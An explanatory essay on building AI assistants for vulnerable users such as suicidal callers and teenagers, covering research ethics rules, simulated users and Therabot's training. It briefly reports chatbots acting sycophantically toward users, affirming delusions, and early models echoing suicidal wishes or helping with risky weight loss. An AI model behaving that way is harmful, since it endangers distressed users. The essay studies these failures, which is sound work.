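# Developing AI Assistants for People Too Vulnerable to Experiment On

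## The problem and the background it needs

AI assistants are programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. Most now run on a *language model*, a system that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Developers are building some assistants for people whom a bad answer could seriously harm, such as suicidal callers to a crisis line, children, and people with psychosis or dementia. An assistant's *intended users* are the people it is for. They are *vulnerable* when an error is more likely to harm them than other people, or when they are less able to notice it, refuse it or recover from it.

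Developers usually improve an assistant by letting people use it and correcting what goes wrong. With vulnerable users, this approach is circular. Developers need evidence from a group to show that an assistant is safe for that group, but to gather it they must have members of the group talk to an assistant not yet shown to be safe for them.

The problem is completely circular only if evidence from other people is worthless, evidence from the intended users always requires exposing them again, and no exposure is acceptable without prior proof. None of these is entirely true. Evidence from other people or from simulations has some value where there is *transfer*, meaning that behaviour learned or measured in one setting holds up in another, here with the intended users. A small, closely supervised exposure carries less risk than a general release, so it may need less proof beforehand.

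Many people have also already turned to chatbots for mental health support. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites one survey in which 24% of a general sample of US adults had used language models this way, and another in which nearly 49% of people with an ongoing psychological condition had. The chatbots were general-purpose products that nobody had adequately validated for this use. These surveys don't show how many users were harmed.

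According to *Shared decision making in mental health*, a blanket label of vulnerability encourages overprotection, which can exclude people from studies and leave little knowledge about those the label was meant to protect. If a developer leaves people with psychosis out of every test, some of them will still use the assistant after its release.

### How developers make an assistant

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. The longest and most expensive computation usually comes early, in *pre-training*. The developer runs the model over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections when it makes mistakes. This produces a base model with a broad grasp of language and a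 great deal of general information. People contribute to this stage through their writing, usually without knowing it. The examples may well include teenagers' public posts, though hopefully not their private conversations with a counsellor.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a base model into the assistant ChatGPT. It first trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the developer rates them, and a small update makes highly rated answers more likely. The ratings combine signals about whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight given to each signal shapes the assistant's behaviour. Some signals come from users pressing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and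 these can favour agreeable answers over good ones.

Before release, OpenAI runs the model through fixed sets of test questions and has experienced staff talk with it at length. If the results look good, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. Feedback after release then informs the next update.

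Ordinary users therefore supply much of the text, some of the ratings and the last round of testing. If the intended users are absent from all of this, the assistant learns from other people's words and preferences. Testing before release might not catch the mismatch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" even for general products, meaning that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

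### Why these users are hard cases

Records of the relevant conversations exist, some in very large numbers, but few developers can access them. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026) draws on more than 1.5 million conversations from Crisis Text Line, a free text service for people in distress. The researchers cannot share the data publicly, even with personal details removed. *GEMCo* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) surveys existing mental health dialogue collections. The openly available ones include chats by paid crowd workers and transcripts of professionals demonstrating their technique. Almost all are in English. The researchers found no collection of complete e-mail counselling exchanges in German, which has over 100 million speakers, so they had to make one from invented cases and role-play.

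Even a developer with full access to the transcripts would struggle to learn from them what did harm. Most conversations with a crisis service do not end in catastrophe, so a developer could read a great many without seeing the failure that matters most. Many also simply stop. Steigerwald and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of 124 real counselling exchanges, donated to research by clients, ended after at most two messages, typically a client's enquiry and one reply. The transcript would look the same whether the reply helped the client or put them off asking anyone again.

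Other harm builds up so slowly that no single message looks wrong. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) counts excessive reassurance that makes a client dependent on the counsellor as one of the harms of counselling. A lonely person who receives fifty reassuring replies may end up with nobody else to talk to, even though each reply was kind. Lee and colleagues ran whole conversations and found that tests scoring isolated answers systematically miss such failures. Short trials can miss them too. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports that most AI projects in mental health are still pilots with small samples and brief follow-up. One of its examples, a 14-day study of 39 adults, would not show dependence that set in during the third month.

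Users also leave out details about themselves that can affect whether an answer is safe for them. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) put questions about health and money to three leading models of that year and used another language model to score the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. The answers scored 5 (safe) for a generic user, but the same answers scored 3 (somewhat unsafe) when judged against profiles of highly vulnerable clients written by professionals in health care and financial advice.

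Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users would get better answers by mentioning their circumstances. They asked regular users of language models which personal facts they would be most likely to include, and added up to five of them to each question. The score for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score given without considering who was asking. The size of this gap is uncertain because no human experts checked the scoring model, but its direction was the same for all three models and both subjects. The gap may be wider in practice, because the people who ranked those facts were filling in a survey, and someone who is ashamed, frightened or delusional will probably disclose less.

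The same people are also bad at reporting errors. A thumbs-down button works only if the user can tell that something went wrong. A nine-year-old may mistake bad advice for good advice, a person with dementia may have forgotten the conversation by evening, and a person with a delusion may be pleased with an assistant that confirms it.

### Vulnerability as a label and as a condition

Research rules mostly treat vulnerability as a property of groups. In *Vulnerability in research ethics*, Findley, Ghosn and Lowe (2024) reviewed 355 legal and regulatory documents governing social and behavioural research in 107 countries and found 68 categories of vulnerable people. The lists varied by region and neglected some obvious groups, such as displaced people and victims of trafficking.

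The bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed thinking of vulnerability in layers instead. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, which examines the exclusion of psychiatric inpatients from genetic research, explains that a person can gain and lose layers one by one, that layers can overlap, and that each depends on the person's relations and surroundings. A layer may lie dormant until it is activated by an event, which *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* calls a trigger. A person whose context changes may therefore no longer be vulnerable in the same way, as *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research* points out.

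Findley and colleagues distinguish inherent vulnerability, situational vulnerability, and vulnerability that the research itself causes. The last kind matters for anyone testing an assistant. For instance, a lonely participant could come to rely on the assistant during a trial and then lose it when the trial ends.

Labels have the practical advantage that a service can apply them in advance, for example by asking for a date of birth before the first message. But a developer cannot predict at that point whether a user will later receive terrible news. Developers therefore probably need both a fixed rule about who may enter a test and a way to notice during a conversation that a user's situation has changed. The problem also extends to assistants for the general public, since any large group of users will include people who have become vulnerable within the past week.

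### An invented example

Suppose a charity runs a free text line where trained volunteers answer messages from distressed 13- to 17-year-olds. On busy evenings the wait is long, and some teenagers give up. The charity wants an AI assistant that replies at once, asks what has happened, offers immediate support, and passes the conversation to a volunteer when it detects signs of danger.

The charity is invented, but similar services exist. *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies* (Badawi, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) analysed 703,975 text conversations from Kids Help Phone, a national service for young people in Canada. In a sample of 129 that crisis responders labelled by hand, anxiety or stress, loneliness, relationships and depression came up often, and discrimination and threats to safety less often. Conversations ranged from 2 to 124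 sentences. Young people's language and troubles also keep changing. The researchers worked with the service's experts to expand its list of issues from 19 labels to 39, and still found themes that the original list lacked, including immigration problems and the burden of caring for relatives. Training conversations for the invented charity would go out of date in the same way.

Suppose a 15-year-old texts the line on Monday about a failed exam. The assistant suggests talking to her parents that evening, which is reasonable advice. At one in the morning on Thursday, she writes again to say she feels sick with worry. She does not mention that her father hit her when he heard about the exam. The assistant has no record of Monday's conversation and gives the same advice. The girl types "ok thanks" and closes the chat.

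She is the same age in both conversations, so a label based on age would not distinguish them, even though the advice is harmless on Monday and dangerous on Thursday. Nothing in Thursday's transcript shows that the advice was dangerous, and she is unlikely to complain. If the charity trained the next version of its assistant on conversations that ended politely, the training data would include Thursday's.

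### Four substitutes for the intended users

Developers have four main ways of putting off, or shrinking, the moment at which someone like her meets an untested assistant.

- *Synthetic data*, training examples that a model writes, replace recorded conversations, on the assumption that the model knows how the intended users express themselves and what a good reply to them would be.
- *Simulated users*, language models that play the user's side of a conversation, replace the intended users as partners in training and testing, on the assumption that they respond to the assistant's behaviour as those users would.
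- *Stand-in participants*, real people such as actors or less severely affected patients, take the intended users' place in a test, on the assumption that the differences between the two groups do not alter what the assistant does or how much harm its errors cause.
- *Staged exposure*, which admits the intended users themselves in small numbers and under supervision, replaces an immediate full release, on the assumption that the first users resemble later ones and that supervisors will notice harm in time to stop it.

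For the charity, these might be, in order, model-written chats about exams and families, a model playing the 15-year-old, young adults recalling how they felt at that age, and a few dozen real teenagers with a volunteer reading every message.

Researchers who build simulated users often acknowledge their assumptions. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tests nine chatbots with 30 simulated user profiles, each combining a psychiatric vulnerability with a conversational aim, and describes the simulated users as approximations that nobody has calibrated on real patients. Mental health professionals found the simulated patients in *SimAI* (2026) realistic, but this does not establish that the simulation works by the same psychological processes as a patient. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) provides some direct evidence for doubt, concluding from simulated retail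 customer-service tasks, a less sensitive subject than mental health, that simulated users may not be reliable proxies for human ones. *DIAL* (2025), which trains simulators on real conversations with a mental health chatbot, seems about right in holding that simulators let developers try out changes without exposing users to the bad ones, and that they should complement human feedback without entirely replacing it.

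Substitutes for the intended users are hard to check, because the natural check is to compare them with those same users. *PSI-Bench* (2026) tests how faithfully models imitate patients with depression by comparing them with human conversations. Actors or crowd workers produced those conversations, because ethics and privacy made authentic therapy recordings unavailable. A simulator could therefore match the conversations closely and still resemble actors more than patients. Steigerwald and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their role-played and invented exchanges with the 124 real ones, which they could study but not publish.

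### Where the evidence comes from

Most published evidence on assistants for vulnerable people concerns mental health and general medicine, and little of it comes from patients. *It's Not Only Attention We Need* (Bucher, Egger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 papers on language models in mental health care. Of these, 37 examined technical feasibility without real patients, and 14 were reviews, opinion pieces or surveys. The other four measured effects on people, but only two included anyone with a diagnosis.

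*Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a narrower set of 20 studies, all on counselling chatbots. It found no registered randomised trial and no independent clinical validation in real care. Three of the studies briefly mentioned possible harms, and none systematically audited its model for safety with high-risk users. Both reviews stopped searching in spring 2025, so they miss the newest systems. *TherapyProbe* (2026) cites a similar figure from an earlier review, which found that 77% of studies of language-model chatbots had gone no further than bench tests with scripted scenarios, the step before pilots with people and trials of clinical benefit.

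Researchers have studied other groups less. For older people, *Research on patient-facing chatbots based on large language models* found nine studies, most of them qualitative. None measured clinical effectiveness or examined a chatbot in full operation in its intended setting.

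## Deciding what may be tested on whom

Before choosing substitutes for the intended users, a developer has to know which tests on those users are off limits. This depends on what a test would do to the participants and what would happen to them without it. People often decide by group instead, saying that suicidal callers or children are too vulnerable to experiment on. That is obviously right about some experiments, but a rule against all of them would forbid asking a 15-year-old whether a greeting sounds patronising.

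### Why these users need protection

Research on people usually depends on consent. An adult who understands a risk may accept it for the benefit of others. Many intended users can't do this, or can't do it when they need help. The limits that keep a young child or a person with dementia from reporting an error also weaken their consent. Someone texting a crisis line will probably agree to anything required to get a reply.

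Refusing is even harder for people who depend on whoever is asking. From the 1950s to the early 1970s, researchers at Willowbrook State School, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, deliberately infected some newly admitted children with hepatitis. The parents had signed consent forms, but the school was overcrowded and for a time admitted children only to its research ward, so a parent who refused might have had nowhere to send the child. A text line has similar power over a teenager with nobody else to ask if it gives quick answers only to those who take part in a test.

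Some errors are also permanent. A developer can correct bad homework advice the next day, but if an assistant misses a suicide warning, the person may die before anyone notices the error.

### What exclusion did in medicine

Doctors and regulators have tried to protect people by keeping them out of research. In the late 1950s, doctors in many countries prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women for nausea. Its maker had not tested it in pregnancy, and an estimated 10,000 or more children had severe malformations as a result. One response was to keep pregnant women out of trials. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised companies to exclude most women who could become pregnant from early drug studies, and it did not reverse this advice until 1993. Pregnant women still fell ill and took medicines, so each prescription was in effect an experiment without a control group, and usually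 nobody recorded the result.

Newborn babies died because of the same ignorance. In the 1950s, hospitals gave the antibiotic chloramphenicol to premature babies at risk of infection. Newborns clear the drug slowly, so it built up in their bodies until their circulation collapsed. Doctors expected some premature babies to die, so in ordinary use the deaths did not stand out. Doctors at a Los Angeles hospital exposed the harm with a controlled study that compared treated babies with untreated ones. They reported in 1959 that babies given chloramphenicol were about three times as likely to die.

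The AMA's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards* quotes the physician Jack Resneck, who describes "impassioned and consistent feedback" that excluding vulnerable people by default had left enormous gaps in medical knowledge, especially about women and children.

The analogy with assistants is imperfect. A pregnant woman got thalidomide from a doctor, who could have noticed a problem, whereas a teenager can open a chatbot without anyone knowing. The excluded group may also use a different product from the one being tested. Keeping teenagers out of the invented charity's trial protects them from its assistant, but not from the general-purpose chatbots already on their phones.

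Young people use those chatbots a lot. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though the survey can't show whether the chatbot made them lonely or lonely people sought it out. In the United States, nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, according to a Common Sense Media survey covered in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots, new research shows* (OPB, 2026). Much of this use is surely harmless, and the advice may be about minor matters such as shoes. Still, it is no longer plausible that a teenager turned away from a trial will avoid untested assistants altogether.

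### The American rules as a decision procedure

Modern American research rules grew out of the *Belmont Report* of 1979, which a national commission wrote after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The report has three principles. *Respect for persons* means letting people decide for themselves where they can, and protecting them where they can't. *Beneficence* means keeping harm low and benefit high. *Justice* means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, which counts against recruiting children from an institution because they are easy to find, and also against a policy that leaves children with products tested only on adults.

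For children, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) turns these principles into four categories in its *Subpart D*. A review board, a committee independent of the researchers, works through the categories in order.

| Category | What the board must find | What the charity might propose |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | The risk is no greater than that of ordinary daily life or a routine examination | Asking teenagers who are not in distress to compare several replies to an invented message about exams |
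| Prospect of direct benefit | The intervention may help the child who takes part; the benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as that of the alternatives | Offering the assistant to teenagers in the queue, with a volunteer approving each reply before it goes out |
| Minor increase over minimal risk | The child gains nothing directly, but the added risk is slight, the experience resembles ones the child already has, and the study should yield vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition | Asking teenagers with depression to read an invented chat about low mood and mark where the assistant misunderstood |
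| Special referral | The study fits no other category but could help with a serious problem affecting children | Sending distressed teenagers deliberately worse replies to see how they react |

In the last case the board can't approve the study on its own. HHS explains that it first consults experts and invites public comment, and that the study must still follow sound ethical principles. The charity's proposal would almost certainly fail. This is a problem for anyone building a simulated user, because a distressed teenager's reaction to a bad reply is what the simulator has to imitate.

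In the direct-benefit category, the benefit has to come from the procedure that carries the risk. The charity could not use the chat's helpfulness to justify a long, research-only questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. The board would have to judge the questionnaire separately.

The board must also decide whose "ordinary daily life" to use as the standard. The 15-year-old in the earlier example lives with a father who hits her. If the board measured risk against her own life, it could allow a study to expose her to more danger than a child from a safe home, on the grounds that she is used to danger. The Institute of Medicine therefore recommended in 2004 that boards use the daily life of an average healthy child.

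Normally, the child must agree to take part and the parents must give permission. *Subpart D* calls the child's agreement *assent*, and a child who merely fails to object has not assented. *Research Involving Children*, archived guidance from the US National Institutes of Health, explains that one parent's permission may be enough for studies with minimal risk or direct benefit. Studies in the other two categories generally need permission from both parents.

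Parental permission is probably the hardest requirement for a crisis line to meet. To ask the girl's father for permission, the charity would have to tell him that she has been texting it. A board may waive parental permission where it would not reasonably protect the children, as with abused or neglected children, if the researchers substitute another safeguard. Without a waiver, the charity would recruit mainly teenagers who are comfortable telling their parents, so its evidence would come mainly from those with the most support at home. An independent youth advocate could stand in for the parents, though a board might reasonably decide that this is not enough.

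### The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethics for medical research, isn't a law, but review boards around the world rely on it. Its 2024 revision treats vulnerability as something that can change with a person's circumstances, like the layers described earlier. Researchers must now weigh the harms of excluding people against the harms of including them. The Publication Plan's *Redefining research ethics for a fairer future* (2025) links the change to earlier guidance that protected pregnant people and inadvertently shut them out of trials.

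The revision still restricts research with people in particularly vulnerable situations. The research has to respond to their own needs, and they must stand to benefit from the results. Researchers should also include them only if the research could not be done with a less vulnerable group, or if leaving them out would make existing disparities worse.

The charity can treat this as a sequence of steps. It can first test with adult volunteers whether the assistant hands over a conversation when somebody writes plainly about suicide. The charity can't learn from them how a 14-year-old hints at suicide, so it then has a reason to involve teenagers. It should not use what the teenagers write to build a product for adult customers.

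### The European Union's rules for real-world tests

The EU's AI Act exempts most research and testing done before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions (Article 2, in the policy database AGORA). *Article 60* sets the terms for real-world tests of *high-risk* systems outside a *regulatory sandbox*, a test programme that an authority supervises. High-risk systems are those on the Act's lists of sensitive uses and regulated products.

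Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to submit a test plan to the national authority and obtain its approval. The test may last up to six months and may be extended by six more. Participants must give free and informed consent beforehand, under Article 61, and may leave at any time without giving a reason. Qualified people must oversee the test. The developer must report any serious incident and, if it cannot fix the problem at once, suspend or end the test. People who are vulnerable because of their age or disability must receive appropriate protection, but Article 60 does not define "appropriate".

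That wording would cover the charity's teenagers but not a 40-year-old whose wife died last week. The approval process has another weakness. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. Separate ethical review remains necessary only where other EU or national law requires it.

The developer must also make sure that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's outputs, which the European Commission's *Recital 141* presents as an additional safeguard. This makes sense for a system that scores loan applications, but it is only partly possible with a conversation. A volunteer can reverse the assistant's decision not to pass on a chat, but can't undo the effect of a message that a frightened girl has already read. The charity could meet the condition in full only by having a volunteer approve each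 reply before she sees it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the Act to extend Article 60 beyond its list of sensitive uses, such as education and employment, to products that existing safety laws cover. National Law Review gives medical devices as an example. The amendments kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms, so the articles on real-world testing now apply. The main obligations for finished high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. The rules that define "high-risk" are also postponed, so it is unclear how firmly Article 60 binds a developer in the meantime.

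Article 60 might not apply to the charity at all. The assistant is probably a medical device if the charity offers it as a treatment for depression, but it may be on neither list if the charity offers it as a friendly listener for bad evenings, even though the same teenagers would send it the same messages.

### The American position on generative mental-health devices

Whether American device law applies also depends on the product's stated purpose. The FDA regulates software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating a condition. On 6 November 2025 the agency asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about a hypothetical product. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes it as a chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy.

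According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee wanted developers to proceed in steps, beginning under a clinician's oversight. It also wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible, so that participants would resemble real patients. Early studies are often less inclusive. Google's clinic study of its medical assistant AMIE, for example, left out some groups of patients.

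The FDA then asked what would change if the patients were 21 or younger. Members recognised that young people badly lack access to care, but they wanted a much higher standard of evidence. They called for large controlled trials with child specialists, continuous oversight by clinicians, and separate designs for different ages. They were very uncomfortable with any product that young people could buy and use without a clinician. The trials they called for would have to enrol minors, so their caution is not an argument for keeping minors out of research.

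At the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

A month earlier, the FDA had published a discussion paper on such devices, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency stresses on its web page that the paper is not even draft guidance. Under the approach being considered, as Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a developer would first run the device through standard tests and then confirm the results clinically. It could do so with old patient records, actors trained to play patients, a study with new patients, or a "shadow" deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it. Most of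 these methods would spare patients any contact with an unproven device.

The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz has found the FDA reluctant to make this trade in practice. If it did, part of the experiment would move out of the trial, where participants have consented, and into general use. Comments closed on 19 October, and the FDA received hundreds, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

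### Product changes that nobody reviews

These protections apply only to certain activities. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart D* (2007) covers research that HHS conducts or supports, and the FDA has similar rules for trials of the products it regulates. American regulations define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that runs an A/B test like OpenAI's can usually describe it as improving a product instead, so it doesn't have to tell a review board, even though some of the users who get the new version may be 15 or suicidal.

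Small services also test AI on vulnerable people. In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of the peer-support service Koko, announced that it had used GPT-3, an early language model, to help write messages to about 4,000 people seeking emotional support. Critics objected that Koko had not obtained an ethics board's approval. Few outsiders would have known about the test if Morris had not announced it.

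Suppose the charity wants to replace its opening question. If it works with a university on HHS funding and randomly assigns teenagers to the old question or the new one, a review board will examine the plan. If it switches everyone to the new question instead, it probably needs no approval, even though this exposes more teenagers to the new question and the charity won't find out whether it made things worse.

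The charity could narrow this gap by sorting changes by risk instead of by whether anyone calls them research. A new colour for the send button does not need a committee's review, but a change to how the assistant recognises danger should go to an independent reviewer, even if the charity never intends to publish anything about it. Review would take time, so a service that updates its assistant every week would have to bundle its riskier changes together.

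### Choosing the comparison

To approve a study for its direct benefit to participants, a board has to compare the assistant with the available alternatives. The result depends heavily on which alternative the board picks.

An assistant looks good fairly easily when compared with no help. Many trials of digital treatments use a *wait-list control*, a group that receives the treatment only after the trial ends. The FDA's committee thought this a poor choice for generative mental-health devices and wanted more robust comparisons. People on a waiting list know that they are going without, which can make them feel worse and make the product look better by comparison. Many will also consult a general chatbot while they wait, so the trial no longer compares the assistant with no help. It would also be indefensible to put a suicidal teenager on a waiting list to get a clean result.

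The assistant may look dangerous when compared with a good human service. Digital Health Insights' *AI chatbots fail key safety tests in mental-health study* (2025) describes a Stanford-led test in which 16 licensed therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. Language models did so 45% of the time for statements expressing delusions, and Noni, a commercial support chatbot, did so 40% of the time overall. These were older models such as GPT-4o, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The human standard was also high, because the therapists averaged seven years of experience, and most teenagers can't text someone with that experience in the middle of the night.

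General chatbots are the most realistic alternative for many young people, so comparing an assistant with them can help show that it would be an improvement. But the comparison can't show that the remaining risk is small, because a product can be safer than a carelessly made one and still be unsafe. Using these chatbots as the benchmark also resembles the mistake of judging the girl's risk by her own violent home, because the charity could impose more risk on teenagers whose current chatbots are worse.

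In practice different teenagers have different alternatives, and some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose 100 teenagers text the charity on a busy evening. Fifty wait for a volunteer, 30 give up and ask a general chatbot, and 20 give up and ask nobody. Count a failure whenever a teenager is in danger and nobody picks it up. Let the failure rate be 2% with volunteers, 10% with the chatbot and 8% with no help. The expected number of failures is then

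50 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.08 = 5.6.

If the new assistant has a failure rate of 5% and answers all 100 teenagers, the charity can expect 5 failures, slightly fewer than before. But the 50 who would have waited are worse off, with 2.5 expected failures instead of 1. Because the assistant is worse than a volunteer but better than no help, the charity does better if it answers only the 50 who would have given up. The expected total then falls to 1 + 2.5 = 3.5.

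The charity can't know for certain who is about to leave, but it could offer the assistant only to teenagers who have waited ten minutes, and keep their place in the queue. Some teenagers who would have waited would still take the quicker option. If 20 of the 50 gave up their place for it, the expected total would rise to 4.1, still below 5.6. The fairest trial would therefore probably compare the existing text line with the text line plus this offer, and record who in either group used other chatbots. The failure rates used here are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain.

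Average results can also hide unfairness between groups. Members of the FDA's committee worried that underserved young people would get automated tools while others got clinicians. The charity's offer would be hard to defend if the charity used it as a reason to recruit fewer volunteers.

### Proof before exposure, or the cost of delay

Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told the FDA's committee that children and adolescents should not use autonomous AI therapy until developers had proved it safe and effective in adults. The Stanford-led researchers also wanted developers to demonstrate safety before release, instead of leaving vulnerable patients to accept the risk. Diana Zuckerman, president of the health research group NCHR, said a vulnerable user can move quickly from a minor problem to a crisis, which is a reason to distrust even products whose labels make them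 sound mild.

Others at the meeting worried more about what people do in the meantime. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a support app called Ash, said that people were already turning to generative AI because of unmet need, and argued that well-designed products could help them at low risk. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built and tested the therapy chatbot Therabot, warned against rigid rules that would tie each product to one diagnosis or require a prescription. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. This argument may be right even though companies stand to gain from it.

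Delaying an assistant harms teenagers only if the assistant would have helped them, and nobody knows whether it would before a trial. The harm from delay is therefore a much better argument for starting a careful trial soon than for skipping one. This argument also conflicts less with Abrams's position than it first appears to, because Abrams was objecting to autonomous tools, and a tool is not autonomous in a trial where a volunteer approves every reply.

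The two camps disagree about how much adult evidence should come first. Tests with adults can reveal faults that would endanger anyone, such as failing to respond to a plain statement of suicidal intent, and it would be reckless to discover those faults in tests with children. However, adult results apply only in part to children, and a complete adult trial could take years. During that time the models would change, and teenagers on the waiting list would keep using whatever chatbot they had. The charity could reasonably test with adults to find the most serious faults, then seek approval for a small, supervised study with teenagers without waiting for proof that the assistant relieves depression in adults.

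## Assembling training material without the intended users

A volunteer can approve an assistant's replies quickly only if most of them are already good. If she has to rewrite each one, she may as well answer the teenager herself. The charity therefore has to build a decent first version from other people's words before any teenager in distress uses it.

The developer would almost certainly start from an existing language model. In Hepburn's *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, Nicholas Jacobson compares three ways of adapting one. The developer can instruct the model to act as a counsellor, supply documents from which software picks relevant passages before each reply, or *fine-tune* the model by training it further on example conversations. Jacobson, whose team fine-tunes Therabot, thinks instructions alone are probably the least effective way to get evidence-based replies. Fine-tuning changes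 the model more deeply, but the model then imitates whatever is in the examples, including their faults.

### Five sources of examples

| Source | What it can teach | Whose consent it needs | How it differs from what users type to a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional guidance, such as treatment manuals | What a helper should do and avoid | The copyright holder's | It uses professional terms and has few users' words |
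| Dialogues that experts write | How to apply the guidance turn by turn | The writers' | The users are invented, usually by calm adults who can spell |
| Archived transcripts | How clients talk and how helpers answer them | The clients', and for children perhaps their parents' | The clients were addressing a person, often aloud |
| Public forum posts | How people describe distress in everyday words | The site's rules may permit the use, but the writers rarely agreed to it | The writers were addressing other sufferers |
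| Synthetic data | Whatever the generating model already knows, in any quantity | Nobody's if the cases are wholly invented; the original clients' if they are based on real ones | The users tend to be tidy, polite and cooperative |

A manual explains how to respond to panic but not how a 14-year-old describes it, while forums have the opposite gap. According to *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), models learn from forums and similar text to connect everyday phrases with medical terms, such as "pins and needles" with paraesthesia. Existing models have learned from a lot of this text, so the charity may benefit without collecting posts itself.

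Archived transcripts have the advantage of real clients, but people write differently to machines. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) used a language model to score customers' messages to human agents and to chatbots. The messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, but were about equally informative and emotional. The study covered only customers with service requests, and a frightened teenager might also tell a machine more or less than she would tell a volunteer.

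Conversations with an earlier chatbot would avoid this mismatch, but a service has them only if it has already exposed people to a chatbot. The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that a generative version of the support app Woebot drew on past user conversations. Some other developers had much less material. DrBot's developers used 7,000 lines of therapy transcripts, and TeaBot's used 240 examples of distorted thinking that psychology students had taken from the literature.

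### Therabot's three sets of training data

Jacobson's team at Dartmouth began work on Therabot in 2019 and tried three of these sources in turn. It started with hundreds of thousands of conversations from peer-support forums. The text was easy to get, and research on groups such as cancer survivors had linked forums to better mental health. But when the researchers told the model that they felt depressed and asked what to do, it answered like another depressed person. Its reply included "I just want my life to be over," according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report.

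The model had learned its task properly. On a forum, people often answer a post about depression by describing their own depression. This may comfort the reader because someone else has been through the same thing, but a program has no such experience to share.

The team then switched to thousands of psychotherapy training videos, in which therapists treat actors or consenting patients. When the researchers asked the same question, the new model replied "Mm-hm". Within about five exchanges it would often trace the user's problems to a parent, even though, as Jacobson told the podcast Depresh Mode (2025), nobody had mentioned the mother. Clinicians found only about one reply in ten acceptable. *The Strange Nervous Rise of the Therapist Chatbot*, a Daily Beast article excerpted on the website of Dartmouth's research centre, describes the same failures in the models trained on forums and transcripts.

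In *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (What's Your Problem?, 2025), Jacobson explains that "mm-hm" can be a good response in person, when the therapist is also nodding and watching. In a chat window, the user sees only the letters. The model's remarks about parents probably had a different cause. A therapist might reach the same conclusion after hearing a patient's history, but the model copied it without the history.

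For the third attempt, the team wrote its own dialogues. Its members worked chapter by chapter through treatment manuals tested in randomised trials, keeping the techniques that would suit a text chat. They invented a patient with a problem and a personality, then wrote both the patient's messages and the ideal replies. Another team member reviewed each dialogue before it entered the training data. By mid-2022 the team judged about nine in ten replies to be what it wanted, and Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives a similar figure for early versions.

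The jump from one in ten to nine in ten is large, but the team did the rating itself, and some of the improvement may have come from better underlying models. More than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours on the work, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. Many of the writers were students, so "expert-written" partly means that they followed expert manuals and checked each other's work.

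Jacobson's team spent the next two years looking for dangerous replies. For example, early versions would help a user lose weight even though the user might have an eating disorder. Whenever the team found a fault, it added dialogues showing a better response. Even so, the team did not anticipate every conversation. In Therabot's later clinical trial, participants described symptoms of sexually transmitted infections, and Therabot gave them medical advice instead of sending them to a doctor. The advice was mostly reasonable, but the team had not wanted Therabot to give any.

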